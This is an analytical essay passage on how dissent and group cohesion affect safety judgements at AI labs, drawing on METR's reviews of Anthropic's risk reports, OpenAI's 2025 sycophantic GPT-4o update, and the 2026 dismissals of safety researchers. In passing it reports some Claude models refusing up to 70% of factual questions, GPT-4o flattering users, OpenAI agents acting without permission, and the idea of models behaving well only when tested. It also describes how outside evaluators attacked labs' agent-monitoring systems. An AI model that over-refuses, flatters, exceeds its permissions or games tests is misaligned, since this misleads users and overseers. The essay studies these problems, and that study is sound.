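Another objection concerned an assumption behind the survey. Anthropic had reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, the risk from automated research was low. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. The survey's key question was about replacing a researcher, so even perfect answers from all sixteen employees would not have tested this assumption.

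METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

So the survey didn't lead Anthropic to miss a danger. But a correct conclusion does little to show that the method was sound, just as a safe landing did little to show that the shuttle's O-rings were sound. METR could confirm the conclusion because it had evidence that didn't depend on the sixteen employees, but it did so months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

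Anthropic told METR it would revise the report. METR expected the new version to mention the missing answer and to specify that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR therefore dropped those two points from an updated review but kept its other objections.

### Why asking only five people again lowers the count

The selective follow-up would have biased the count even if everyone felt free to answer honestly. Suppose the question is ambiguous, and anyone asked again has a 20% chance of switching, in either direction. If Anthropic re-asks only the five who gave a higher answer, it should expect 5 × 0.8 = 4 higher answers to remain. Re-asking all sixteen would add an expected 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 from people who originally chose "unlikely", for a total of 6.2.

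| Chance that a person switches when asked again | Higher answers left if Anthropic re-asks only the five | If it re-asks all sixteen | If it re-asks only the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

Re-asking only the five can lower the count or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. A lab that wanted to make its model look dangerous could instead re-ask only the eleven.

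Anthropic's explanation, that the five had misunderstood the threshold, is more plausible than random switching. At a 20% switching rate, the chance that at least four of the five would switch is about 0.7%. But if five people out of sixteen misread a question, some of the other eleven may have misread it too. One of them might have chosen "unlikely" because they imagined replacing a senior researcher, for example. A clarification could have moved that person's answer up, but Anthropic reported following up only with the five. It could have avoided the problem by sending everyone the same clarification, or by rewriting the question and giving it to new people.

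### A factor of "less than 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low, and disclosed that the filters had been off for about eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic hadn't been obliged to reveal much of the report's contents, some of which he found alarming. He thought better of the company for disclosing them, assuming it hadn't left out the worst.

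METR reviewed two parts of this report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and its comments didn't change their conclusions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the same section. That review may have caught some mistakes, but Anthropic's staff use Claude all day, so the company can't assume that Claude's errors are independent of theirs.

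METR published the second review, on automated research, on 5 November. By then the main issue was the one METR had raised in the spring, whether AI was speeding up research well before it could replace researchers. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a company reaches the threshold for this when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

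In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

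METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than 2, so the public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

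Staff had therefore recorded the uncertainty in the private version, but the public version left it out. Similarly, in February, five doubtful answers out of sixteen were reported as "none". NASA's top-level briefing on the O-rings had also left out the concern about cold. Each time, readers further from the evidence got a more reassuring account than the people who had worked on it. In August the slant was slight, because Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

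### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

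Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure.

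Anthropic's staff thought the effect on their own work was much larger. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see, so later voters may have followed earlier ones.

The two figures aren't necessarily inconsistent. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, explains why in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times, for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a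 simple model that weights the two equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find. She calls the result very uncertain, and its closeness to the poll could be a coincidence.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

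Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. As Brinsa reports, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up too.

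### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus, across which the company's position changed. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

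The policy allows for this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it. It includes expectations because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. By the time the scores show a faster trend, a lab has already done the work that the threshold was supposed to govern.

The 2 November admission describes a safety-relevant change that Anthropic failed to notice in time, which makes it a better test of cohesion than the February survey. It doesn't prove that the August report was wrong, because that report covered models up to 15 July and the admission was partly about models that didn't yet exist.

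### Cohesion, survey design or incentives

Anthropic's staff don't seem to have agreed on what its models could do. Nearly a third of the sixteen surveyed initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". According to SmarterX, the same sixteen reported productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must reflect differences between their jobs, but it doesn't suggest that they had settled on one estimate of the model's usefulness. In October staff still had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

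The survey's design can explain the February result even if cohesion played no part. If Anthropic had given the same form to sixteen strangers, messaged only those who gave a worrying answer and counted a non-answer as a no, it could easily have reported the same result. The form also told respondents what their answers would be used for, so even an employee who held shares in the company and cared nothing for its mission would have had a reason to avoid triggering stricter safeguards.

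Anthropic's incentives are less clear in the later episode. A lab has reasons to play down a sign of danger, but faster research may also appeal to investors, and a company can be sued for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The legal pressure on Anthropic to be complete was greatest in the prospectus.

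Cohesion could have affected the survey in two ways. The five employees may have found it awkward to disagree with a colleague who messaged them personally, and loyalty or friendship would have made disagreeing harder. METR's summaries of the exchanges give no sign of this, but they might not show it. The survey's designers may also have all assumed that the danger would begin only when a model could replace a researcher. If respondents shared that assumption, recruiting more of them would not have helped much.

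Outsiders were also slow to see the acceleration coming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's own team hadn't expected it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised.

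That weakens the case against Anthropic's culture, because the mistake may have been hard to avoid. But the comparison has two flaws. The outsiders had far less information than Anthropic's staff. Many of them also belong to the same AI safety community, so the two groups may share blind spots. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

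A better comparison would vary the wording and the respondents separately. Anthropic could give the original survey to half of a group of employees and a neutrally worded version to the other half, then do the same with outside researchers from other fields who had used the model for just as long. If the original version produced more "unlikely" answers in both groups, the wording would be the cause. If insiders chose "unlikely" more often than outsiders on both versions, something about being an insider would be affecting their answers. Anthropic would need about 62 people in each group being compared, a small fraction of its staff, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 30% in the share who think the threshold is met.

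A gap between insiders and outsiders still wouldn't prove that cohesion caused it, since employees may know the model better or have more money at stake. Measuring how strongly each employee identifies with the company, and how many shares they hold, would help separate these explanations. The researchers would also need to know whose answers were right. The February survey asked everyone whether one event would happen within three months, so it could provide very little evidence about anyone's judgement. If each person instead estimated the probability that the model could do each of twenty specific research tasks in three months' time, Anthropic could then test the model on all of them and see whether the most loyal staff had made the least accurate forecasts.

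## OpenAI: testers' doubts about GPT-4o and three disputed dismissals

Anthropic's survey can't show whether staff had doubts they didn't express. In April 2025, OpenAI staff raised a doubt about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### How the update got through

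OpenAI explained its mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of ideal answers, then scoring the model's own answers with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

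Each change had looked beneficial on its own. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.2. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead.

In OpenAI's testing, the combined model scored well on most automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. These users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The product team had come to treat that return rate as an important measure of success.

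Expert testers also spend time talking to each new model, in what staff call a "vibe check". Some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression. The company released the model because of positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

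The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team named the problem on Slack but put something vaguer in its formal feedback. In that case, whoever made the decision was weighing a vague concern against numbers, even though some testers could have told them what was wrong.

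### Premature consensus or an ordinary mistake

The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI development, said that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. It also noted that strange models are common and that working out what is wrong with one can be very hard.

Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. When testers feel uneasy, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that 90% of sound updates do well in a user trial but only 20% of flawed ones do. A good trial result then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 7%, and a release looks reasonable. But if flawed updates do just as well in trials as sound ones, the chance stays at 25%.

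The trial could not have given much reassurance about this flaw. OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well on both. The training and the trial shared a blind spot, much as reviewers do when they have all learned the same methods. The trial was also too short to show how people's relationship with the chatbot would develop. In its first, briefer explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

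So the release depended on a safety assumption that a model users liked in a brief trial would be good for them. Not all staff accepted that the model was ready, which rules out premature consensus about the update itself, but they may have reached one earlier about the measurements. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used the product was "controversial at the time" when OpenAI began doing it in 2023. Two years later it was routine. The published accounts don't settle whether the sceptics were persuaded without anyone checking the limits of the measurements, which would be premature consensus, or merely lost the argument to the product team, which authority and commercial incentives would better explain.

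The decision to release looks to me like an ordinary error in weighing conflicting evidence. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because the problem was already known. An outside researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own published rules for its models discouraged flattery. OpenAI also had staff researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. All of this could have happened without a close-knit culture. The testers disagreed with the decision, had colleagues to discuss it with, and were overruled.

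OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

These rules can also delay sound updates. On the invented figures above, 100 updates would include 10 flawed ones and 90 sound ones. If the testers' unease always blocked a release, it would stop 6 of the flawed updates and 18 of the sound ones, or three unnecessary delays for each flawed update caught. That may be worthwhile when a delay lasts a week, but a product team with a growth target will notice the delays more than the harm it avoided. OpenAI gave no figure for how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the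 company can say how good their instincts are.

Commercial pressure also continued after the episode. Chief executive Sam Altman said the version that OpenAI restored in April was too flattering as well. Going back further would have meant giving up improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

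### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with incidents in which its AI agents acted without permission. The most serious affected Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate it independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

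OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give details or connect the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). Its 9 October statement cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

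The day before that statement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required and deny leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's models. They also write that they heard rumours about a shared board memo that nobody at the company had ever raised with them.

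Each also gave an individual account:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
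- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, an investigation found that they had | They acted within the company's norms as those stood |
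| Were the rules clear? | Yes | Staff were still working out policies for the Hugging Face investigation |
| Did their safety work play a part? | No | Balesni says yes, and Korbak says his contact with METR was the stated reason |

Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired all three, that it had brought in METR itself, or that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's work. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information they mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The two accounts are also more compatible than they sound, because someone can break a written policy by doing what colleagues have done for a year, and a company can sincerely enforce that policy without having warned anyone that it was about to start.

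Korbak and colleagues write that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that used to be normal. This claim matters most for catching errors, but the public evidence for it is thin. The three had lost their jobs and had a reason to believe they had been treated unjustly. They offer no survey or named witness, though frightened colleagues would be unlikely to volunteer their names. OpenAI's staff had not been timid before this, and the letter mentions a petition on the pace of AI development that 394 of them signed.

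OpenAI's reply doesn't answer the claim, because the remaining staff's fear depends on what they think the company punishes, whatever its actual reason was. Even if OpenAI is entirely right about all three, a researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong has to guess which of her own conversations with an outside evaluator might get her fired. A clear rule would let her talk freely up to the limit. Without one, the safe course is to stay well short of it, so she gives up many conversations that the company would have allowed and that an evaluator may need to notice something the lab has missed. The three therefore ask OpenAI to say how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise to give evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

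Both sides appeal to trust but mean different things by it. OpenAI said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust", by which it seems to mean confidence that employees will protect its information. The researchers want to be able to raise problems, including with outsiders, without fear. A lab needs some of both, since details of a frontier model could help a careless competitor. The letter also shows that the researchers identify strongly with OpenAI. They describe its mission as central to their lives and are still trying to influence the company after it dismissed them, much as Packer would predict of loyal members who think their group is harming itself.

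### David Robinson's complaint

Two days after news of the dismissals broke, David Robinson announced that he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch had reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals.

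Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he objected to OpenAI's trial-and-error practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

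The GPT-4o episode shows why people believe in trial and error and where it could fail. OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within two days and reversed the update within five, because users could see the problem and the company could undo it. People might get no such warning from a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, and some harms can't be reversed. Staff who had seen trial and error work many times could keep trusting it after the risks had changed, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings.

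OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put the launch first, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson's argument, because he was worried about problems that such tests would not find.

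### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI had an earlier dispute about what its staff could say. In May 2024, both leaders of its Superalignment team left. The team was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Lawfare, he also complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, resignations had greatly reduced the number of long-term safety researchers at the company by August.

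Most people who left were not free to speak as Leike did. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have been there. The company said it would not enforce the clause, removed the promise from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual.

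A threat can deter criticism even if no one carries it out. If a departing researcher holds $1 million in shares and sees a 10% chance of losing them by speaking critically, criticism has an expected cost of $100,000, and she may well leave it to someone else to speak up. The agreements also affected current staff. Former employees are often the best source on why their old colleagues kept quiet in a meeting, and current staff could have learned from them whether their own doubts were unusual.

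### Silence from fear and silence from agreement

If nobody objects at a release meeting, the staff may have seen a flaw and be afraid to mention it, or they may have missed it because they all hold the same mistaken belief. There may also be no flaw. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart by watching the meeting.

Two hypothetical labs each have ten reviewers and the same flawed safety test. In the first, where reviewers are afraid to speak up, eight see the flaw, but each has only a 5% chance of saying so. In the second, where reviewers think alike, each has a 4% chance of seeing the flaw, and anyone who sees it says so. The chance that nobody objects is about 66% in both labs (0.95⁸ in the first and 0.96¹⁰ in the second).

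| What the lab does | Chance of silence in the fearful lab | Chance of silence in the like-minded lab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Offers an anonymous channel, which raises the chance of reporting a known flaw to 80% in the fearful lab | Less than 0.001% | 66% |
| Adopts a new method that makes the flaw visible to all ten | 60% | 0% |

Each remedy nearly eliminates the silence in one lab and does almost nothing in the other. An anonymous channel could also mislead managers in the like-minded lab, who may take a lack of complaints as proof that the test is sound. The figures for the fearful lab assume that reviewers decide independently whether to speak, but real people influence one another. Seven reviewers may be embarrassed into objecting if the eighth objects and keeps her job, or all eight may stay silent after one unexplained dismissal.

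A lab could find out which problem it has by surveying its staff about a safety test, with a randomly chosen half answering under their names and the other half answering anonymously. If 5% of the named group and 30% of the anonymous group express doubts about the test, people are hiding their doubts. If both figures are 5%, fear is a less likely explanation, provided that staff believe the survey is really anonymous.

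If staff don't believe it, each person can toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person has doubts. About half the staff will say yes because of the coin, so if 620 out of 1,000 say yes, the true share of doubters is roughly (0.62 − 0.5) × 2, or 24%. No version of the survey can show whether the people without doubts are right. To find out, the lab needs evidence from people or methods that don't depend on the same assumption.

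When fear keeps employees from voicing doubts, newer colleagues can also come to agree sincerely. A new employee who never hears anyone question a test will reasonably conclude that nobody doubts it, and will build her own work on it. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the longest-serving people at OpenAI. At that rate of growth and turnover, the people who once hid their doubts could soon be a small minority, and an anonymous survey would find very little doubt.

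## Which structures keep dissent alive

Each arrangement below has to be judged against the failure it is meant to fix: nobody sees a flaw, the people who see it keep quiet, or someone with more power overrules them.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The easiest structure to set up is a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the group's favoured plan whatever she thinks of it. This could help when members share the same beliefs, because somebody has to look for counterarguments. It could also help when members keep their doubts to themselves, because the role gives a nervous member an excuse to object.

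The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Participants considered a compensation case and read arguments attributed to other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. They learned that two of the others shared their preference for a low payment. In some groups a third person, B, agreed as well. In others B argued for a high payment, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments either way, so any difference in participants' thinking between these two conditions had to come from what they believed about B's sincerity.

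*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce the view they already held. In the paper's own experiment, some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position she was arguing, some knew that she disagreed, and some did not know her view. The researchers assessed the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, even when participants knew that the advocate believed the position she had been assigned to argue.

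In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. She also said that a sincere challenge frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether a dissenter who is wrong also improves the group's decision. Students in groups of three had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points, and among those the best candidate had three good and three bad, while every rival had four good and two bad. A group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members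 knew.

The researchers asked the students for their preferences first and used the answers to form the groups.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups in which every member had the full information chose correctly. Among the rest, groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. In one group that agreed, members told each other whom they preferred and then chose him without mentioning any facts.

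The benefit of a wrong dissenter barely reached statistical significance, and an older experiment by Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also couldn't randomly assign who favoured the right candidate, so some of the 62% may be due to better judges. Still, with almost no extra effort, a lab could copy the useful part of this design by having reviewers write down their verdicts on a test before they meet and making sure the group includes some who disagree. Anthropic already had a sincere dissenter, Vendrov, in November 2022, but he had talked himself out of objecting.

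If everyone believes in the test, the lab has no sincere dissenter to invite, and an assigned one is probably better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found better decisions when groups used devil's advocates or similar techniques, but note that the benefit might come from the more structured discussion. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups to compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans.

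Neither kind of dissent protects anyone from being overruled. Boisjoly was as sincere as a dissenter can be.

### Separate teams with a few links between them

Dividing a lab into teams can help prevent everyone from coming to hold the same beliefs. Fang, Lee and Schilling modelled this kind of division in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010). In their model, reality is a long list of facts, and each member of an organisation has opinions about them, some right and some wrong. In each round, a member looks at the contacts who score higher than she does and may adopt their majority opinion on each fact.

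The facts come in bundles, and a member earns points for a bundle only by getting every fact in it right. In a bundle of five, someone with four right scores no better than someone with none, so colleagues have no reason to copy her. She may even lose her four correct answers by copying people who score higher on other bundles. If everyone can copy everyone, an organisation quickly discards many ideas that were nearly right.

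Fang and colleagues started with closed subgroups and then redirected some of the links inside them to people in other subgroups. When the subgroups had no outside links, a good answer stayed with the people who had found it. When they had many, the whole organisation agreed too soon. Organisations did best in the long run with a moderate number of outside links. This held when the researchers varied the complexity of the problem, the rate at which reality changed, and staff turnover, all of which are high in an AI lab.

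For example, forty researchers in eight teams of five have 80 links inside their teams if everyone is linked to all their teammates. Redirecting eight of these links to run between teams would give each team an average of two links to other teams and leave the overall density unchanged.

In the model, members can see who is scoring higher. That is realistic for tests on planted flaws, but not for judging whether those tests will work on the next AI model. Semi-isolated teams also duplicate work and take longer to agree. Silos built for secrecy don't count as semi-isolated teams unless somebody carries results between them.

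### Teams that challenge the lab's own case

A lab can also make objecting part of someone's job. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced a team at Anthropic called Alignment Stress-Testing, which would look for ways the company's alignment strategies could fail. Its best-documented assignment was to review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review, and the report came out with their review and one by METR.

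A stress-testing team mainly addresses silence. An ordinary colleague who criticises a report may look difficult, but criticism is a stress-tester's job, and she looks as if she hasn't done it if she finds nothing. Publication also helps, because a published objection is harder to lose than a memo like those Leon Ray wrote about the O-rings. The team does less about shared beliefs, because its members trained in the same lab and on the same literature as the people they review.

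What happens to a stress-testing team's objection depends on whom the team answers to. Under Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and they informed the board. Stress-testers could therefore persuade these two officials but couldn't stop them. That gave the stress-testers less power than the independent technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA after the Columbia shuttle disaster.

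Anthropic showed internal objections to outside evaluators, which reduced the risk that managers would bury them. A manager who dismisses an objection that an evaluator has read has to expect to be asked why. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the stress-testers' review. It did something similar in early 2026, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

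### Tests by a rival lab

Developers may unintentionally train a model to do well on the tests they built themselves, a weakness that a rival's tests don't have. In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards outside the models switched off, and published the results that August.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models overall, or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which too readily helped simulated users with harmful requests. All of both companies' models except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions well when instructions conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of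 factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were less useful.

The published results don't show how many blind spots the exercise removed. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy in GPT-4o, having withdrawn an update because of it in April. Some of the differences also reflect choices more than oversights, since a company may prefer a model that refuses too often over one that guesses. Still, the exercise gave each lab evidence that its own tests could not have produced.

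The models were also already public, so nobody could have used the findings to delay a launch. Testing unreleased models would be more valuable, but it would give a competitor an early look at a product. OpenAI and Anthropic are also less independent of each other than most rivals, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The clearest evidence that outsiders catch what insiders miss comes from security work, where an attack either succeeds or fails. METR's *Updates* lists two examples from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and also found several.

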